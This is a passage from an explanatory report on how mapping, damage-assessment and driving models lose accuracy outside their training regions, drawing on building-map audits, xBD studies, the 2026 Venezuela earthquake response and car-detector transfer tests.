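Comparing maps with hand-labelled buildings can show which of them is closer to the truth. Lahrichi, Allabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Global Building Area Estimation Products*, did this in July 2026 for four worldwide products:

- TEMPO, Microsoft's map of building density
- GHSL, the European Commission's map of built-up land
- Global Building Atlas (GBA), which merges existing footprints and fills the gaps with detections from 3-metre images
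- Overture, which merges OpenStreetMap with other footprint datasets

Lahrichi and colleagues compared the building area in each grid cell on each map with the area in hand-drawn outlines from ORBITaL-Net, a collection of 128,000 satellite images with 1.49 million buildings. Thirty analysts drew the outlines on images with 45 cm pixels, and a colleague and then an expert checked each set. The table gives R², with the error in total building area in brackets. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and a value below 0 is worse than assigning every cell the average area.

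| Continent | TEMPO | GHSL | GBA | Overture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 0.76 (+14%) | −0.37 (+131%) | 0.72 (+2%) | 0.62 (+0.4%) |
| Asia | 0.77 (−11%) | 0.59 (+10%) | 0.70 (−21%) | 0.57 (−37%) |
| North America | 0.90 (−3%) | 0.48 (+41%) | 0.89 (−4%) | 0.88 (−5%) |
| Oceania | 0.86 (−3%) | 0.42 (+20%) | 0.81 (−5%) | 0.83 (−5%) |
| South America | 0.89 (−8%) | 0.73 (+8%) | 0.92 (+2%) | 0.85 (−13%) |

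Three of the four products are less accurate in Africa and Asia. Lahrichi and colleagues conclude that this is true of all four, but GHSL did better in Asia than in North America or Oceania. Overture's total for Africa was almost exactly right despite an R² of only 0.62, because its overestimates in some areas offset its underestimates in others.

National income explains only part of the pattern. TEMPO had an R² of 0.87 in high-income countries and 0.77 to 0.79 in the three poorer groups, with no steady decline from richer to poorer. GBA had an R² of 0.83 in high-income countries and 0.73 to 0.74 in the poorer groups. The products also did about as well in South America as in North America. If wealth affected accuracy mainly by changing how houses look, we would expect accuracy to fall more steadily with income.

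Some of the difference in R² between continents may come from how much building area varies between cells, rather than from the map's accuracy. Suppose a map's typical error (root mean square) is 200 square metres per cell on two continents. If the building area per cell has a standard deviation of 400 square metres on one, R² is 1 − (200 / 400)² = 0.75. If it has a standard deviation of 800 square metres on the other, R² is 0.94. Lahrichi and colleagues report R² and total area for each continent but not the typical error, so readers can't correct for this.

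The audit also does not include a local baseline, so although the lower scores for Africa and Asia are evidence that users there get a worse map, they do not show how much of the difference comes from distribution shift.

Most of the products did worse in dense cities. In areas with at least 1,500 people per square kilometre, Overture's R² fell to 0.46, from 0.67 at moderate density, and it missed a quarter of the building area. GBA's R² fell from 0.75 to 0.64 and TEMPO's from 0.80 to 0.69. Only GHSL did best in dense areas, and its R² there was only 0.41. In the African comparison, maps agreed more in towns and cities, but that study used a different measure. Sekara and colleagues looked at whether a cell contained any building, which is easy to get right in a city, while Lahrichi and colleagues looked at how much of the cell the buildings covered.

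### The World Bank benchmark of September 2026

Balogun and colleagues, most of them at the World Bank, tested seven products in 135 cities, communities and municipalities, many of them in the Global South. They combined reference outlines from four sources: humanitarian mapping campaigns on OpenStreetMap, World Bank projects, the SpaceNet 7 dataset and a University of Edinburgh survey of informal settlements in Cape Town.

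Three of the products are sets of outlines, which the researchers matched with the reference building by building, usually requiring an IoU of at least 0.5. The other four are grids, which the researchers compared with the reference in cells of 10 or 100 metres, counting a cell as built-up if it contained at least 20 square metres of building. The table gives medians across the study areas. WSF Tracker is a map of settlements by the German Aerospace Center, and 3D-GloBFP is a set of footprints with building heights.

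| Product | Compared by | F1 | Error in building area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overture | Outline | 0.786 | +9.3% |
| GBA | Outline | 0.564 | +12.4% |
| 3D-GloBFP | Outline | 0.458 | −4.5% |
| Open Buildings Temporal | 10 m cell | 0.680 | +12.3% |
| WSF Tracker | 10 m cell | 0.568 | +171.9% |
| WSF Tracker | 100 m cell | 0.904 | +184.5% |
| TEMPO | 100 m cell | 0.821 | +14.6% |
| GHSL | 100 m cell | 0.813 | +54.4% |
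| Open Buildings Temporal | 100 m cell | 0.782 | +16.5% |

Overture has the best score for individual outlines, 0.786. WSF Tracker's 0.904 is higher but much easier to achieve, because a 100-metre cell counts as built-up if it contains even one small house. WSF Tracker also marks nearly three times as much area as the buildings cover, so it would suit locating settlements but not estimating how much housing they contain. 3D-GloBFP would suit the second purpose better than the first, because it had the lowest F1 for outlines but the most accurate total area.

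For the four grids, accuracy rose with building density. The rank correlation between density and F1 was 0.58 to 0.75, and scores were generally lowest in squares with fewer than 20 buildings per square kilometre and highest in those with more than 300. At least some of this pattern would occur even if the maps were equally good everywhere, because false detections lower F1 more where buildings are rare, as in the earlier example of prevalence shift. The correlation is therefore a good reason for caution when using these maps in sparse countryside, but weak evidence that the detectors are worse at finding buildings there.

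The accuracy of the outlines depended more on building size than on density. GBA and 3D-GloBFP did worse where the average building was smaller than 80 square metres. Among outlines of 20 to 40 square metres, 71 to 81 per cent had no match in the reference, depending on the product. Many of these are probably fragments of larger buildings or other objects, but some could be real houses that the people who drew the reference missed.

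Balogun and colleagues removed all buildings under 20 square metres from both the maps and the reference, to avoid counting drawing errors. Round huts less than about 5 metres across therefore do not affect any of these scores.

The benchmark sorts results by density, building size, source of the reference data and date, but neither it nor the audit by Lahrichi and colleagues sorts them by roof material. Some of the errors linked to size or density might therefore come from thatch, or the reverse.

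*Auditing geospatial datasets for biases* (2024), by Caroline Gevaert, Buunk and van den Homberg, examined building data for disaster risk management. Balogun and colleagues describe it as a study of biases related to socio-economic conditions and types of settlement in four sets of building outlines, limited to two countries. The newer benchmark, which Gevaert also co-wrote, covers far more places but does not sort them by wealth, so it can't show whether the earlier findings hold more widely.

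### Old images and shared sources

Audits often compare a map with a reference from another year. If a district has grown since the reference year, a newer map will show houses missing from the reference, and the audit will count them as false detections. Balogun and colleagues measured this effect for WSF Tracker, which has a new edition every six months. Choosing the edition closest in date to the reference images raised F1 by 0.060 on average and by up to 0.351.

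In the audit by Lahrichi and colleagues, the reference images date from 2010 to 2020, half of them from 2017 or earlier, while TEMPO's map is from late 2023. Some of the 14 per cent that TEMPO appeared to overestimate in Africa could therefore be new housing. For other maps, nobody can correct for this because the image dates are unknown or mixed. *Assessing the impact of building footprint dataset choice for health programme planning* lists images from multiple years as the source of both Google's and Ecopia's footprints.

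A map can also score well because it shares data with the reference. Overture contains OpenStreetMap buildings, and many of the benchmark's reference outlines come from OpenStreetMap campaigns. Balogun and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised Overture's scores, which were lower on SpaceNet 7. Where an Overture outline matched a reference building, the median IoU was 0.965, compared with 0.625 for GBA. For the house of 10 by 8 metres used earlier, an IoU of 0.965 corresponds to a shift of only 18 cm, less than half a pixel in a 50 cm image. Two people who traced the same roof separately would rarely come so close, so many of Overture's matched outlines are probably the same drawing as the reference.

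The maps also share sources. GBA includes footprints from OpenStreetMap, Google and Microsoft. *TEMPO* (2025) describes a model trained on labels from Overture and Google. GHSL's training data include older maps by Microsoft and Facebook. GBA and TEMPO may therefore repeat the errors of Google's detector, and a user who checks one map against another would take their agreement as evidence that both are right.

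Comparing maps also cannot reveal a settlement that is missing from all of them. Sekara and colleagues left out cells that all three maps showed as empty, so a village absent from all three would not have lowered the overlap. They suggest combining several maps to reduce errors, but warn that this may only add noise if every map is inaccurate in rural and less developed areas.

Better references would solve much of this, but they are scarcest where the maps seem to be weakest. Balogun and colleagues note that GBA's developers compared several sets of outlines in 28 cities on five continents but left out Africa because they lacked suitable official data. In the Asian cities, average precision was 27.9 out of 100 for GBA, 8.7 for 3D-GloBFP and 6.5 for Microsoft's map. Drawing new outlines by hand helps, but people also make mistakes. *A manually interpreted geo-dataset of building footprints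 in complex urban poverty areas* states that interpreters differ significantly when they map the same kind of area, and that the true state of housing in poor districts is largely unknown.

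## Disaster damage mapping and humanitarian use

After an earthquake or a storm, relief agencies need to know where buildings stand and which are damaged. Damage assessment means grading each building from overhead images, usually one taken before the disaster and one after. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* that experts still make most rapid damage maps by eye, which is slow and hard to scale up when several disasters strike at once.

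A model maps damage faster than human analysts, but each disaster requires it to work in a region it wasn't trained on. The buildings are unfamiliar, the satellite and viewing angle may be too, and damage looks different depending on the hazard. A tornado strips roofs and a wildfire leaves ash, while an earthquake can crush a ground floor under a roof that looks intact from above.

### The xBD dataset

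Most damage models learn from xBD, which Gupta and colleagues released in 2019 for a contest called xView2. It contains satellite images of 19 disasters, with pixels of about 30 to 80 cm. Annotators outlined some 850,000 buildings on the earlier images and gave each one of four grades:

| Grade | Signs |
|---|---|
| No damage | No water, structural damage or burn marks |
| Minor | Partly burnt, water around the building, missing pieces of roof, visible cracks |
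| Major | Part of a wall or roof has collapsed, or water or mud surrounds the building |
| Destroyed | Scorched, fully collapsed, covered by water or mud, or gone |

A single damage scale for fires, floods and earthquakes leaves some boundaries between levels vague. Water around a building can mean minor or major damage, and cracks in a wall rarely show from above.

### Familiar and unseen disasters

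The contest tested models on new images of disasters that were also in the training set. A model could be trained on one street hit by a tornado and tested on the next. In *Assessing out-of-domain generalization for robust building damage detection*, Benson and Ecker (2020) compared models' scores on familiar disasters with their scores on disasters they had not been trained on. They trained two networks on 11 disasters and tested them on the other eight, a split that Gupta and Shah had used for an earlier model. The networks were a two-stream ResNet50, which is a standard design, and Dual-HRNet, which had come fifth in the contest. In the table, the first number in each cell is for familiar disasters and the second is for new ones.

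| Model | Overall score | Finding buildings | Grading damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Shah | 0.66 → 0.50 | 0.79 → 0.77 | 0.60 → 0.37 |
| Two-stream ResNet50 | 0.74 → 0.44 | 0.83 → 0.77 | 0.70 → 0.30 |
| Dual-HRNet | 0.75 → 0.61 | 0.85 → 0.80 | 0.71 → 0.53 |

All three models found buildings almost as well in new disasters as in familiar ones, and most of the drop in performance came from grading damage. The ResNet50 and Dual-HRNet models scored nearly the same on familiar disasters, but their scores were 0.17 apart on new ones. Testing on familiar disasters, as the contest did, therefore did not show which would do better in the next emergency.

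The fall in the grading score from 0.70 to 0.30 could reflect a failure on one grade or a large decline on all four. The published figures suggest that the score is the harmonic mean of the four grades' F1 scores, which one bad grade can pull down sharply. For example, F1 scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 give 0.73, and lowering only the last to 0.1 gives 0.28. Benson and Ecker also had no local baseline, so some of the loss may come from harder disasters.

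They then held out only two or three disasters at a time. The ResNet50's score fell from 0.74 to 0.60 and Dual-HRNet's from 0.73 to 0.67. The models had more training data this time, and the held-out disasters were more like the ones they had trained on. For example, when the Moore tornado was in the test set, the Joplin and Tuscaloosa tornadoes, also in American cities, stayed in the training set. Mapping damage from an earthquake in a country with no images in xBD is probably closer to the earlier, harder test.

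Two simple adjustments recovered part of the loss. One recalculates the network's internal averages on the new images, which needs no labels, and the other averages the network's weights over the last rounds of training. Together they raised the ResNet50's score from 0.44 to 0.59 on the eight new disasters.

### Disagreement about the task

Studies published since then are hard to compare because they define the task differently. In October 2026, Cioppa and colleagues sorted the definitions by what the model has to produce. Some models give a whole image crop a yes-or-no damage label or one of several damage grades. Others grade every pixel, and a third group finds each building and grades it.

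The unit a model grades, such as an image crop or a pixel, affects what responders learn. An image crop marked "no damage" may show an intact house, part of a house or bare ground. Grading pixels merges neighbouring buildings with the same grade, so counting them requires further processing. Some datasets also have a "possibly damaged" grade, which records the annotator's doubt rather than the building's condition.

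Some researchers treat damaged buildings as anomalies, rare exceptions to a normal pattern. Cioppa and colleagues object that a disaster changes how the whole area looks, and that damage is not always rare. In one study they cite, almost 40 per cent of the buildings counted as damaged.

They argue for grading individual buildings with whatever sensor is available, even without an earlier image. Nobody can know which satellite will pass over first or whether a usable earlier image will exist. This would make the task more realistic, but also harder in some regions. When a thatched house burns down completely, the later image may show only ground, and without an earlier image or an existing outline, the model has no building to grade. In their review, they also conclude that performance on unseen events and regions remains an open problem.

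### Grading the street instead of the house

Damage tends to cluster because neighbouring buildings experience the same shaking or wind and often have the same type of construction. A model can therefore score well by estimating damage across the neighbourhood, with little use of the individual building's features. In October 2026, Guo, Wan and colleagues tested nine models for this shortcut in *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery*.

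In the xBD test set, 80 per cent of the 53,850 buildings had the same damage grade as at least three-quarters of their neighbours, meaning buildings within about 30 metres. The models tested graded 94 to 96 per cent of these correctly, but did much worse on buildings that differed from their neighbours. Where fewer than a quarter of the neighbours had damage, the models detected only 50 to 68 per cent of damaged buildings. Where at least three-quarters had damage, they recognised 57 to 78 per cent of intact buildings as intact. These two groups, together with damaged buildings whose neighbours mostly have a different damage grade, make up only 3.6 per cent of the test set, so they barely affect the overall score.

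To test whether isolated damage is simply harder to see, Guo and colleagues cut buildings out of their images, with a 4-pixel rim, and pasted them unchanged onto vacant land in other scenes. They used 500 damaged buildings that had stood among damaged ones and 500 intact buildings that had stood among intact ones, and report the results for disasters other than floods. The last column of the table shows the results with a remedy described below.

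| Pasted building | Labelled damaged, original models | Labelled damaged, with remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged, moved among intact buildings | 11–23% | 42–54% |
| Intact, moved among badly damaged buildings | 73–87% | 27–44% |

The seam around a pasted building probably does not explain these errors, since it would tend to push the models towards one answer, and the same procedure produced opposite errors. The models also gave a damage grade to between 56 and 89 per cent of sites from which the researchers had removed the building. These results are strong evidence that the seven models tested rely on a shortcut. The paper extends this conclusion to two models that take building outlines as input, but reports no relocation results for them.

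Floods are an exception because the grading scale refers to water around the building, so a model that uses the surroundings is consistent with the scale's definition of damage.

The remedy adds two networks to an existing model and multiplies the three sets of probabilities. One network receives only the building and its rim. The other receives the surroundings, but during training the researchers often replaced these with another building's surroundings so that they no longer predicted the correct label. Overall scores rose slightly, and errors on the exceptions fell by 8 to 18 per cent. The shortcut is not the only cause of these errors, since even a network given little but the building missed 38 to 46 per cent of isolated destroyed buildings, perhaps because they are rare in the training data and look different from the wide debris fields of clustered destruction.

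Such errors matter more where damaged buildings often stand among intact ones. In xBD's non-flood disasters, 10 per cent of damaged buildings stand among mostly intact ones. In İslahiye, a Turkish town hit by the February 2023 earthquakes and absent from the training data, the figure was 43 per cent. Three models labelled 1, 32 and 31 per cent of the town's 72 destroyed buildings as destroyed. The remedy raised these figures to 32, 41 and 42 per cent, still under half. On the snow-covered outskirts, one model marked 11 of 38 intact buildings as damaged, apparently because snow had changed the ground around them. The remedy reduced this number to two.

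### A new model for every disaster

Microsoft's AI for Good Lab trains its models on data from the disaster being mapped. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, it built a model specifically for the city of Mandalay. Juan Lavista Ferres, the lab's head, told Fortune (2025) that "the Earth is too different" for one standard model to work everywhere.

*HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz et al., 2026) describes the lab's current platform, which lets analysts train a damage-mapping model on imagery of the disaster itself without writing code. An analyst opens the image taken after the disaster and marks areas of damaged building, intact building and background. A U-Net trains on those areas and then labels every pixel in the scene. The program lays existing building footprints over the result and calculates the share of each building's pixels labelled as damaged. The user chooses how large that share must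 be for a building to count as damaged. One round of labelling, training and review takes an hour or two.

A faster method fits a simple classifier to the features a pretrained network extracts from each building footprint, much like the roof classifiers described earlier. The analyst clicks on a few damaged and intact buildings, and the program scores the rest within seconds. In a trial on xBD with 1 per cent of the labels, the best versions ranked a random damaged building above a random intact one about 84 per cent of the time. The figure for a conventional network was 77 per cent with the same share of labels and 88 per cent with all of them. The simple classifiers were trained and tested on different scenes from the same disaster, as they would be in use.

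Training on imagery of the disaster area deals with unfamiliar roofs and damage, but HASTE still takes its building outlines from Microsoft, Overture or similar maps. A damaged house missing from those outlines is not counted, however well the model has learned to recognize the local damage.

The lab and its partners have checked several of these maps:

| Response | Checked against | Precision | Recall |
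|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling Fork, Mississippi, 2023 | Field data | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Black River, Jamaica, 2025 | Images read by eye | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Montego Bay, Jamaica, 2025 | Images read by eye | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| St Elizabeth, Jamaica, 2025 | Images read by eye | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Toamasina, Madagascar, February 2026 | Images read by eye | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Toamasina, Madagascar, March 2026 | Images read by eye | 0.87 | 0.83 |

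The Mississippi figures, which first appeared in *Rapid building damage assessment workflow* (2023), are the only ones here from a field survey. The other checks relied on people looking at the same images as the model. They can't see a cracked column under an intact roof either, so they would count that building as correctly marked intact.

A check on the ground can give a much worse result. Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025) compared the lab's map of damage from the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey with the condition of health facilities. The map, from *Turkey Earthquake Report* (Robinson, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), showed an estimated 3,849 damaged or destroyed buildings in four cities. According to the HASTE paper's summary of the comparison, the map left 94 per cent of undamaged facilities unflagged but flagged only 43 per cent of the damaged ones. One likely reason is that rubble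 often falls outside a building's outline, where the program does not count it. Looking for damage across the surrounding area raised the share of damaged facilities found to 71 per cent but produced more false alarms.

### Venezuela, June 2026

Earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck northern Venezuela about 40 seconds apart on 24 June 2026, according to UN-SPIDER's *Supporting the International Response*. The Microsoft lab trained models on five satellite scenes covering about 210 square kilometres of the coast around La Guaira. The lab flagged 8,410 of 72,162 buildings as damaged, or 11.7 per cent, according to Nueva Prensa's *Microsoft utiliza inteligencia artificial para evaluar daños en edificaciones tras los terremotos*. Cloud hid another 3,004 buildings.

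The first published figures were higher. On 27 June, CR Hoy's *Mapa en 3D revela dimensión de catástrofe en La Guaira* (2026) reported that a Microsoft map showed damage to nearly 30 per cent of buildings in La Guaira. The earlier map may have covered a smaller or worse-hit area, so the difference does not prove an error. But anyone who applied that figure to the whole coast would have expected about two and a half times as much damage as the later map showed.

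The technology news site ENTER.CO reports that Microsoft compared the model's predictions with damage reports from residents, but it gives no figures. *HASTE* reports precision and recall for Jamaica and Madagascar, but not for Venezuela.

Comparing the map with residents' reports would measure only part of its accuracy. Suppose 200 people report damaged buildings and the model has flagged 150 of them. Recall among the reported buildings is 0.75, but we still don't know how many of the other 8,260 flagged buildings are damaged. The recall figure could also be unrepresentative, because people who have lost power, lack a phone or have fled send fewer reports. Microsoft called the results preliminary and said that field validation was essential.

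The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOTOSM), which coordinates volunteer mapping for relief work, produced a separate assessment with a model trained on xBD. Its dataset, *2026 Venezuela earthquake*, covers 48,291 buildings in La Guaira, Catia La Mar and Caraballeda, the three towns on Microsoft's map. The model graded 14 per cent of the buildings as damaged, or 3 per cent excluding minor damage, so agreement with Microsoft's 11.7 per cent depends heavily on what counts as damaged.

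Volunteers then reviewed areas where the AI had detected damage. In HOTOSM's *Validated damage areas*, an area is confirmed as damaged if more than half of the volunteers who see it mark it as damaged, and otherwise stays uncertain. This can remove false alarms, but it cannot find damage the models missed if volunteers see only flagged areas. According to the dataset's notes, most damage in Caracas was inside buildings or in weak lower storeys, where it was invisible from directly above.

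Other counts do not show which map is right. Researchers at Oregon State University used satellite radar to estimate that 58,870 buildings across the affected region were probably damaged or destroyed, according to Free Press Journal's *Satellite assessment indicates widespread damage*. By 24 August, inspectors had rated 11,001 of 60,785 residential buildings (18 per cent) as high risk, as DisasterAWARE's *Venezuela's June 2026 Earthquake Doublet* reports. But inspectors probably started in the worst-hit places, and "high risk" does not mean visibly damaged. A proper test would compare the inspectors' ratings with the maps building by building.

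### From a missing house to a wrong decision

Remote estimates can reach decision-makers quickly. *The power of data* (UNDP, 2026) describes how the United Nations Development Programme's rapid assessment of Venezuela fed into the government's recovery plans and helped determine which municipalities to prioritise and where to send engineering teams. The agency estimated 1.2 million tonnes of rubble on 29 June, then 2.1 million by mid-July, after sharper images and field checks. At 20 tonnes a truck, that increases the number of loads from 60,000 to 105,000. The estimate combined AI, building footprints and engineering assumptions, and UNDP does not say how much of the error came from each.

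Maps can also help when they are incomplete. A measles and rubella vaccination campaign in Malawi relied on Facebook's maps of where people live. A vaccination team first needs to know which parts of the countryside are inhabited, so that it does not spend days crossing empty land. If a map shows only 30 of a village's 50 houses, the team still goes there and can see the other 20, but it may never visit a village that the map misses entirely. For planning visits, missing a whole village is therefore far worse than missing the same number of houses scattered over many villages.

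Ordering vaccines leaves less room for mapping errors. A hypothetical district has 8,000 houses in a town and 2,000 thatched houses in villages. The map shows 95 per cent of the town houses and half of the village houses. Each house has five people, 15 per cent of whom are children due a dose, and planners add a 10 per cent reserve.

| | Children | Houses on map | Doses sent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
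| Town | 6,000 | 7,600 | 6,270 | +270 |
| Villages | 1,500 | 1,000 | 825 | −675 |
| District | 7,500 | 8,600 | 7,095 | −405 |

The district as a whole is 5 per cent short of doses, but the villages lack 45 per cent of theirs while the town has some left over. An accurate total does not solve this. If planners know from a census that there are 7,500 children and use the map only to divide the doses, the villages get 872 and are still 628 short.

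When a damage model assesses only the houses on a footprint map, its errors multiply with the map's. For example, two neighbourhoods might each have 1,000 houses, 200 of them damaged. If the map shows 95 per cent of the houses in the first and 50 per cent in the second, a model that finds 80 per cent of the damaged houses on the map would flag 152 in the first and 80 in the second, ignoring false alarms. An agency that sends aid or clears roads according to these counts would put the second neighbourhood behind the first, although the need is equal. Ranking by the share of mapped houses flagged would treat them alike, at 16 per cent each, but would still understate how many families need shelter.

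Such errors probably fall more heavily on poor settlements, since the African maps compared earlier agreed less in poorer areas. Size limits can add to this imbalance. Some of the HASTE damage totals for Jamaica and Madagascar cover only buildings larger than 50 square metres, which excludes a house of 8 by 6 metres. But people in larger buildings are not always richer, and neither *HASTE* nor the HOTOSM dataset breaks down its Venezuelan errors by wealth or type of construction.

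These map errors are documented, but the harm to people is mostly inferred from them. The accounts by UNDP, Microsoft's researchers and HOTOSM do not describe a family that went without aid or a village that got too few vaccines because a model missed buildings. Such cases would be hard to find even if they were common, because a settlement missing from the map is also missing from the list of places to check afterwards. Field checks, local officials and requests from residents may also correct many of the errors before anyone acts on them.

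Vaccination campaigns could collect better evidence with little extra work, because their teams already travel from village to village. The teams could record every inhabited place missing from their map, along with its roofing and the number of children there. Comparing the number of doses sent with the number of children found would then show how often children missed a vaccination because their house was not on the map.

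## Vehicles, drones and weapons outside their training region

A car, drone or weapon may act on a detection within a fraction of a second, before anyone has checked it, whereas people can inspect a damage map first, as volunteers did after the Venezuelan earthquakes.

Such systems usually look at an object many times, but this corrects only some errors. Suppose a car's model misses 20 per cent of pedestrians in any one image for random reasons, such as blur. The chance that it misses the same pedestrian in five images in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. If the missed 20 per cent instead all wear a kind of clothing absent from the training images, the model will probably miss each of them in all five images, and so will every other car with the same software. Errors caused by a move to a new region often repeat in this way.

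A system could slow down or ask for help when its confidence score is low. But a network's confidence may stay high while its accuracy falls, as in the earlier example of the walled animal pen.

### German and American cars

*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) measured how much accuracy car detectors lose when they are trained in one country and tested in another. It used five public datasets. KITTI covers the area around Karlsruhe, Germany, in clear weather and daylight. Argoverse (Miami and Pittsburgh), Lyft (Palo Alto) and Waymo (Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco) cover American cities, and nuScenes covers Boston and Singapore.

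They trained the same detector, PointRCNN, on each dataset and tested it on all five. PointRCNN uses only lidar and draws a three-dimensional box around each car. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the true box, calculated from their volumes, was above 0.7.

On fully visible cars within 30 metres, the model trained on KITTI had an average precision of 11.9 out of 100 on the Waymo data, compared with 85.3 for a model trained on Waymo. On the German KITTI data, the Waymo model scored 13.1 and the KITTI model 82.5. The locally trained models scored far higher on the same data, so the drops are not simply due to a harder target region.

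The main problem was the size of the boxes. When the researchers lowered the IoU required for a match to below about 0.4 in the German tests, models trained elsewhere scored about as well as the model trained in Germany. These models were finding the cars but drawing boxes that suited the cars in their own training data. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup about 5 metres long, and in Germany it was a compact car about 4 metres long.

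As an illustration, take a pickup 5 metres long, 2 wide and 1.8 high, and a predicted box 4 metres long, 1.8 wide and 1.5 high that fits inside it:

IoU seen from above = (4 × 1.8) / (5 × 2) = 0.72

IoU in three dimensions = (4 × 1.8 × 1.5) / (5 × 2 × 1.8) = 0.60

The box counts as correct when judged from above, but not in three dimensions. The real results had the same pattern. The German model scored 45.2 on the Waymo data when only the outline on the ground counted, but 11.9 in three dimensions.

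To confirm the role of size, the researchers corrected the dimensions of each detected car's box but left its position and direction unchanged. This raised the German model's score on the Waymo data to 77.1, closing 89 per cent of the gap to the local model. On the Lyft data, the same change closed 65 per cent of the gap. Car size was therefore the main cause of both gaps, though other differences mattered more on the Lyft data than on the Waymo data.

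Wang, Chen and colleagues then tried a correction that needs only the average length, width and height of cars in the target region, which could come from vehicle registration or sales records. They resized each labelled car in the source data by the difference between the two regions' averages, moved the lidar points on the car to match, and fine-tuned the detector on the altered scenes. The table compares this with other corrections.

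| Method | KITTI model on Waymo | Waymo model on KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Add the average size difference to each predicted box | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| Fine-tune on source scenes with resized cars | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| Fine-tune on 10 labelled target scenes | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| Give each detected car its true size | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| Train in the target region | 85.3 | 82.5 |

Adding the size difference to the detector's output boxes worked badly. It overcorrected, because the detector had already partly adjusted the boxes to the cars it was detecting. Resizing the cars in the training data worked much better, and using ten labelled scenes from the target region worked better still.

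The datasets also used different sensors, one lidar for KITTI and five for Waymo, so geography may not explain the whole gap. Lidar does not record colour, so the result is not direct evidence about thatch or mud. It does show that a model can score very low because it draws badly sized outlines around objects it has found, as with the shifted outlines of small huts. Such an error could still be dangerous on a road, because a box that is a metre too short makes the planning software treat a metre of the car as free space.

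### From Boston to Singapore

Many newer driving systems plan a path directly from sensor data. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained one such planner, SparseDrive, only on drives in Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore. The test measured path error, the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took.

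| Test area | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Holland Village, Singapore | 1.32 m | 0.51% |
| One-North, Singapore | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Queenstown, Singapore | 1.08 m | 0.10% |

Path error was about twice as high in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. The comparison did not include a planner trained in Singapore, so some of the difference may come from streets that are harder to navigate.

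The Boston score may also be too high, because driving models can memorise the places they were trained on. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6 per cent of test scenes in NAVSIM, a standard driving benchmark, lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They split the data again so that training and test locations hardly overlapped, then used the same 7,941 scenes, which were in neither training set, to compare models trained on the old and new splits. The old training set often included other drives through the same streets, while the new one included none.

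Three planners that use cameras or lidar scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, without this earlier exposure. The score penalises leaving the road, collisions and slow progress. A planner with no sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost only 1.5 points. For DiffusionDrive, which lost the most, the gap was 6.9 points where an old training drive had passed and 0.7 points elsewhere. Planners trained on the old division also drew stretches of road that no camera could see. This is strong evidence of shortcut learning, in which planners memorise particular streets instead of learning to interpret streets in general.

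Poh and colleagues put the overlap in the standard split of nuScenes, which contains the Boston and Singapore drives, at about 85 per cent. If the Boston test of SparseDrive used that split, part of the planner's advantage in its training region probably came from memorisation.

Poh and colleagues also left one city, Pittsburgh, out of training. Two planners lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. Löwens and colleagues had earlier removed Pittsburgh too and found no drop, but they tested a different planner on a benchmark that includes artificially re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues did not use such scenes in their comparison, so both results may be correct.

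Simulations that supply the road layout directly can test driving skills separately from vision. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy, the program that chooses a car's movements, to imitate drivers in Boston. In simulated Singapore traffic, it reached its goal in 42 per cent of attempts, compared with 55 per cent for a policy trained on drivers in Singapore. The Boston policy left the road in more than half of its failures. In one example, a policy trained on Singapore drivers kept to the left in Boston and hit an oncoming car.

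The gap of 13 percentage points may understate the effect of the move, because the local policy was weak. A policy that copied the recorded human drives, within the simulator's limits on movement, succeeded 88 per cent of the time. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues also trained the Boston policy further in a simulator built from Singapore's road map, without any recordings of Singapore drivers, and its success rate rose to between 87 and 94 per cent. The same kind of training on Boston's roads helped much less, so most of the gain seems to have come from learning the local road layout.

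*TerraZero* (2026) gives contrary evidence. A policy trained in simulated American cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, while one whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. The American policy had apparently learned to follow lane direction rather than simply keep right. Policies with nearly equal realism scores could still differ in performance. In the experiment by Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, the Boston and Singapore policies differed by only 0.02 on a similar realism score but by 13 points in success. However, the American policy in *TerraZero* also did well on a safety measure in Singapore, so the change of driving side evidently did not make it fail.

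Neither simulation tests whether a camera system can recognise unfamiliar surroundings. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) come closer in *ScenePilot-4K*. They took a model that receives images and answers in text, trained it on 200,000 samples from China, and tested it in Europe, Japan and South Korea, the United States and a group of other countries. Its scene descriptions scored 92 to 93 out of 100 in every region, but it chose the right driving action only 12 to 13 per cent of the time.

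The high description scores are weak evidence of good transfer. Another AI model wrote the reference descriptions to a fixed pattern (weather, time of day, road type, number of lanes), and GPT-4o scored 93 without any training on the dataset. The low action scores are also hard to interpret, because the comparison doesn't include the same model's score in China. A version trained on samples from many countries chose the right action 30 per cent of the time in a worldwide test. This suggests that training in only one country hurts performance, but the two tests used different scenes.

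Companies report more favourable results. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve, a British developer of driving software, says that after 500 hours of American data its UK system came close to matching its UK performance in the United States. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* adds that the system lagged when it first drove there and improved fivefold after 100 hours of local data. Without the underlying error rate, that figure is little guide to safety, because a fivefold improvement could mean 5 kilometres between errors instead of 1, or 500 instead of 100. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that a single model drove in 90 cities on three continents without retraining. This suggests that varied training data can produce a system that works in many places, but the number of cities does not indicate how often the car made mistakes.

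### Drones near buildings

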